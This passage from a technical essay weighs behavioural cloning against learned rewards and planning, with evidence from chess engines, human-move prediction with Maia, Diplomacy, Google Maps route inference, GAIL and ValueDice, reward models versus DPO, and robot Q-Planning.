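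The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a goal is simpler than a policy, because all three networks replace a search with a stored function. It does show a practical limit of the parsimony criterion, since the amount of information in each label can matter as much as the simplicity of the behaviour. Human demonstrations, like the clone's labels, record little information about each decision.

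Comparing the same program with and without search is a better test of planning. Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, which learned by playing against themselves, can each use a network to guide a search or choose moves without search in two ways. A search of 400 simulations added 440 Elo points to Leela and 478 to AlphaZero, compared with the better of each program's two modes without search.

The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people. But in a tournament between programs its rating was 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that labelled its data. The network took 57 milliseconds per position, and that version of Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds. Some of the gap between networks and search comes from how the networks learn. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024)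 spread each value label over neighbouring bins, and the resulting network solved puzzles about as well as AlphaZero with search.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested a small network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The network's rating against other programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. A search program needs little more than the new starting position to adapt, though they didn't run one for comparison. Chess thus supports the claim that a planner is the shorter and more adaptable description. It also shows that a direct mapping can become very strong when an engine labels billions of examples.

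### Predicting what people play

Stockfish plays chess better than any person, so it is a poor model of how people play. A comparison of methods for imitating people should test whether a planner makes their moves easier or harder to predict.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from Maia, a family of chess networks cloned from the games of players in narrow rating bands. The strongest Maia learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays hundreds of points below them, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. This pattern is to be expected if cloning captures a player's intuition but not the calculation that follows.

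Jacob and colleagues added a search to Maia without retraining it. At each position s, the search explores the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c τ(s, a) √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1),

where Q is the move's estimated value so far, τ is the clone's probability for the move, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves. A large c keeps the search close to the clone's habits, and a small c lets the values decide. The table shows how often each version predicted the human's move, in per cent. For Go, they used their own clone of professional players.

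| Players | Clone alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The gains in prediction are small, but the standard errors are only about 0.1. In chess, the gains grow with the players' rating, which fits the idea that stronger players calculate more. Playing strength improved far more than prediction did. With some settings, the search beat the clone in over 90% of games and also predicted people's moves better, but with c at 0.5 it predicted them worse than the clone did.

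They found a similar balance in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once. Their policy π maximises its expected value minus λ KL(π‖τ), a penalty for departing from the clone. For a single decision with known values, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose the clone plays a natural but weak move, with value 0.4, 70% of the time and a better move, with value 0.6, 30% of the time. The policy plays the better move 34% of the time with λ = 1 and 76% of the time with λ = 0.1. In Diplomacy, the values depend on what the other players do, so the algorithm has to recalculate repeatedly. With λ = 0.1, the policy predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of the orders.

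These results only partly support the criterion for deliberate behaviour, because a planner that didn't draw on the clone modelled people less well than the clone did. The planner was also given the true rules and goal, so the comparison didn't involve recovering a reward, a task that is harder in games other than chess.

### Choosing a route in Google Maps

Drivers don't always take the fastest route, and nobody has a complete list of what they care about. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) recovered a reward from 110 million recorded trips. Each road segment has a reward of zero or less, and the planner picks the route with the highest total. Training raises the rewards of the segments that drivers took and lowers those of the segments that the current planner would have picked.

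The table shows how often the planner's route exactly matched the driver's in nine cities and regions. The parameter counts are for the worldwide versions of the models.

| Reward | Parameters | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | none learned | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | none learned | 42.7% |
| Linear function of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
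| Separate number for every segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Network plus a number for every segment | 360 million | 50.3% |

Worldwide, the last of these rewards raised exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%.

Barnes and colleagues give two reasons for learning a reward here. First, their road map has 200 million states, so a table of the best turn for every position and destination would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ entries, while the reward needs only about one number per road segment. Second, learning a reward makes routing faster, because they can compute the rewards once, store them and use a fast route-finding algorithm. A learned policy would have to run at every junction of every requested route.

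This is the maze with many goals on a much larger scale, but it gives the criterion only limited support because the study didn't include a clone. A network that takes the destination as an input wouldn't need a table, and its accuracy on these trips is unknown. The demonstrations also came from people using the app's navigation, so some of these people were probably following routes it had suggested.

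The learned rewards were also less compact and less portable than the usual argument for rewards implies. The linear reward achieved only about a third of the improvement over the hand-tuned penalties. Most of the rest required a separate number for every road segment, partly because those numbers can correct mistakes in the map. For example, one road in Nottingham was marked as private because of a gate that is never closed, and training raised its reward enough for routes to include it again. Rewards trained in one region predicted routes less well in others.

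### Few demonstrations, many practice runs

The best-known evidence against cloning comes from simulated robots that walk and run. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argued that cloning tends to need a lot of data because it fits single steps and its errors compound, while a cost function compares whole trajectories. Their method, GAIL, trains a policy against a classifier. It matched the expert even when there were too few demonstrations for cloning to work.

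GAIL also learned by interacting with the simulator, while cloning used no interactions. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the number GAIL needs at about 3 million for tasks of this kind. GAIL's advantage could therefore come from its classifier, from these interactions or from both.

A later method called ValueDice beat cloning with a single recorded run and no practice. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that the clone did well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting. ValueDice's code included a penalty that limits overfitting, and without it ValueDice did badly too. With *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, cloning nearly matched the expert, as ValueDice did with its penalty.

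One theoretical reason for the tie is that, without practice, neither method has any information about states the expert never visited. Li and colleagues prove that in small problems with one recorded run, the cloned policy is exactly the one that best matches the expert's distribution of states and actions, as measured by one standard distance. ValueDice uses a different distance. They prove a more limited result for that distance, and the two methods behave alike in their experiments.

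Cloning had looked so weak in 2016 because Ho and Ermon trained on scattered steps from each run instead of complete runs. In these simulators, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and every run starts in nearly the same place. A clone trained on a complete run can therefore stay close to the recorded path as long as small errors don't grow much, but gaps in the recording leave it with no examples to follow for parts of that path.

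Li and colleagues then let the methods interact with the environment during training. With a complete recording, this made little difference to ValueDice. With ten recordings that kept only every twentieth step, ValueDice failed even with this interaction, but DAC, a relative of GAIL, succeeded. Interaction can therefore make up for gaps in the demonstrations, depending on the algorithm.

The evidence from these tasks fits the criterion. Walking suits a direct mapping, and the supposed advantage of recovering something like a reward disappears when both methods have the same data. But the tasks are easy in an unusual way, because a robot that can retrace one run hardly needs to generalise. Li and colleagues recommend benchmarks with random effects and more varied starting states, where the result could be different.

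### When judging is easier than writing

A language model's dynamics are so simple that practice can't teach it anything about them, which makes language models useful for studying the value of a reward. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why developers get better results by training a reward model first and then using reinforcement learning. Their data are pairs of summaries labelled with the one people preferred, rather than demonstrations, but they expect much the same argument to apply to behavioural cloning.

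The direct method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), adjusts the language model to make the preferred summary more probable relative to the other one. In the two-stage method, a reward model first learns to predict the preferences. The language model then writes new summaries, the reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on those rankings.

In theory, the extra stage shouldn't help. The reward model learns only from the original pairs, and the new summaries add no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if training is perfect and the reward models can represent exactly the same functions as the policies.

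In experiments that used the same starting model, preference data and training loss for both methods, the two-stage method nevertheless had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o. A reward model could even improve a language model that had already been trained directly on the same preference pairs.

They then tested several explanations for the gain. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make training easier even if they contain no new information. The gain also persisted when all the summaries in the pairs came from one model, which is evidence against the idea that reward models make better use of varied data. A version of the parsimony criterion held up best. On this explanation, judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so training finds a simple reward first and then has to search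 only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

If this is right, the gain should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, a good judge is nearly a good writer. The two-stage method improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- **Summaries scored by ROUGE-L.** This score measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the right order. To predict it, a reward model has to know the reference for each text, and a model that knows the reference can just write it out. The two-stage method brought no improvement.

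In ordinary summarisation, a much smaller reward model also picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the size of the language model. This suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

Of these comparisons, this one supports the criterion most directly, because both methods used the same human data and neither had to learn the dynamics. The support is still indirect, because two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and GPT-4o supplied both the preferences and the final verdicts in that test. The explanation also implies that the gap should close with enough data, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues think that even the full dataset is far too small to show the gap closing.

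A theorem in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) weakens one part of the argument. A language model trained by DPO can also act as a judge, with the reward

ln π(answer) − ln π₀(answer),

where π₀ is the model before training. Swamy and colleagues found such judges less accurate than separate reward models, and their explanation is that these judges have to learn the harder job of writing. The theorem shows that they don't. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, and training doubles it while every wrong answer becomes slightly less likely. The correct answer now has a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, and every wrong answer has a negative one. The model can tell right from wrong, but it still writes the correct answer only twice in a million attempts.

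So the difference in accuracy may have another cause. The theorem doesn't cover the other part of the argument, that a simple reward narrows the search for a policy.

### Robots that learn from their failures

Robotics researchers have begun to combine cloning with values or rewards. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, learned a reward model and a model of the robot's surroundings, so that the robot could plan how to recover from a mistake. On a dozen manipulation tasks, their method beat diffusion policies cloned from the same demonstrations. Training the cloned policies on five to ten times as many demonstrations didn't close the gap. But the method also learned from interaction, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reward.

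*Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the two gains separately. Its method, Q-Planning, leaves a large cloned policy unchanged and trains a second network, Q, to estimate how well an action chunk will turn out. The reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 at every other step, and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.99, so a success 138 steps away is worth 0.25 and one 120 steps away is worth 0.30.

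The robot samples up to 64 chunks from the cloned policy, weights each by exp(Q/λ), and executes their weighted average. This resembles the formula for a single decision in Diplomacy. In both, the candidates come from the cloned policy, and higher-valued ones get more weight.

At first, Q trains only on the clone's own demonstrations. The robot then practises for ten rounds of 100 runs per task, and Q also trains on the results, including the failures. The table shows percentage success rates in simulation.

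| Tasks | Clone | With Q, no practice | With Q, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.5 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| RoboTwin (two arms) | 83.2 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| Average | 92.1 | 93.4 | 97.6 |

Without practice, Q added 1.3 percentage points on average, which is small enough to be chance. Even the 3-point gain on LIBERO-10 amounts to six more successes in 200 runs. The small gain isn't surprising, because Q can learn from the demonstrations how soon success will come, but none of them fail.

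Practice added another 4.2 points. To test whether practice alone explained the gain, Giridhar and colleagues gave cloning the same number of practice runs on LIBERO-10 and retrained it on its own successes. Cloning levelled off at 93.5%, while Q-Planning reached 99%. Most of the improvement therefore required both practice, which produced failures, and a value function that could learn from them. Failed runs can't improve a clone, because training on them would only teach it to copy the failures.

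The gains were larger on a real two-armed robot. Each task had 100 demonstrations, and the robot practised for five rounds of 20 runs.

| Task | Clone | With Q, no practice | With Q, after practice | Clone retrained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Put a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

Q seems to have helped a good deal here even before practice, though 40% and 65% are only five successes apart if each figure comes from 20 runs, as seems likely because the figures are multiples of 5%. The improvements from the first column to the third are too large to be luck.

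It is less clear how Q produces them. Giridhar and colleagues set λ to 1, and Q lies between 0 and 1, so no chunk can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The robot therefore executes something close to a plain average of its chunks, and the averaging itself may help. On LIBERO-10, choosing the single chunk with the highest Q reached only 95%, even with practice. A test with equal weights would help separate the effect of Q from that of averaging, but the main comparisons don't include one.

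Q-Planning also can't discover a behaviour that the clone never proposes, and on the real robot a person has to label every run as a success or a failure. The reward comes from those labels, not from the demonstrations, so Q-Planning isn't inverse reinforcement learning. It supports the criterion because a single yes or no per run is about as short as a reward can be, and it improved the policy in a way that more cloning didn't. But using those labels to choose good actions required a value network with about a billion parameters, a clone with several billion, and a hundred practice runs for each task.
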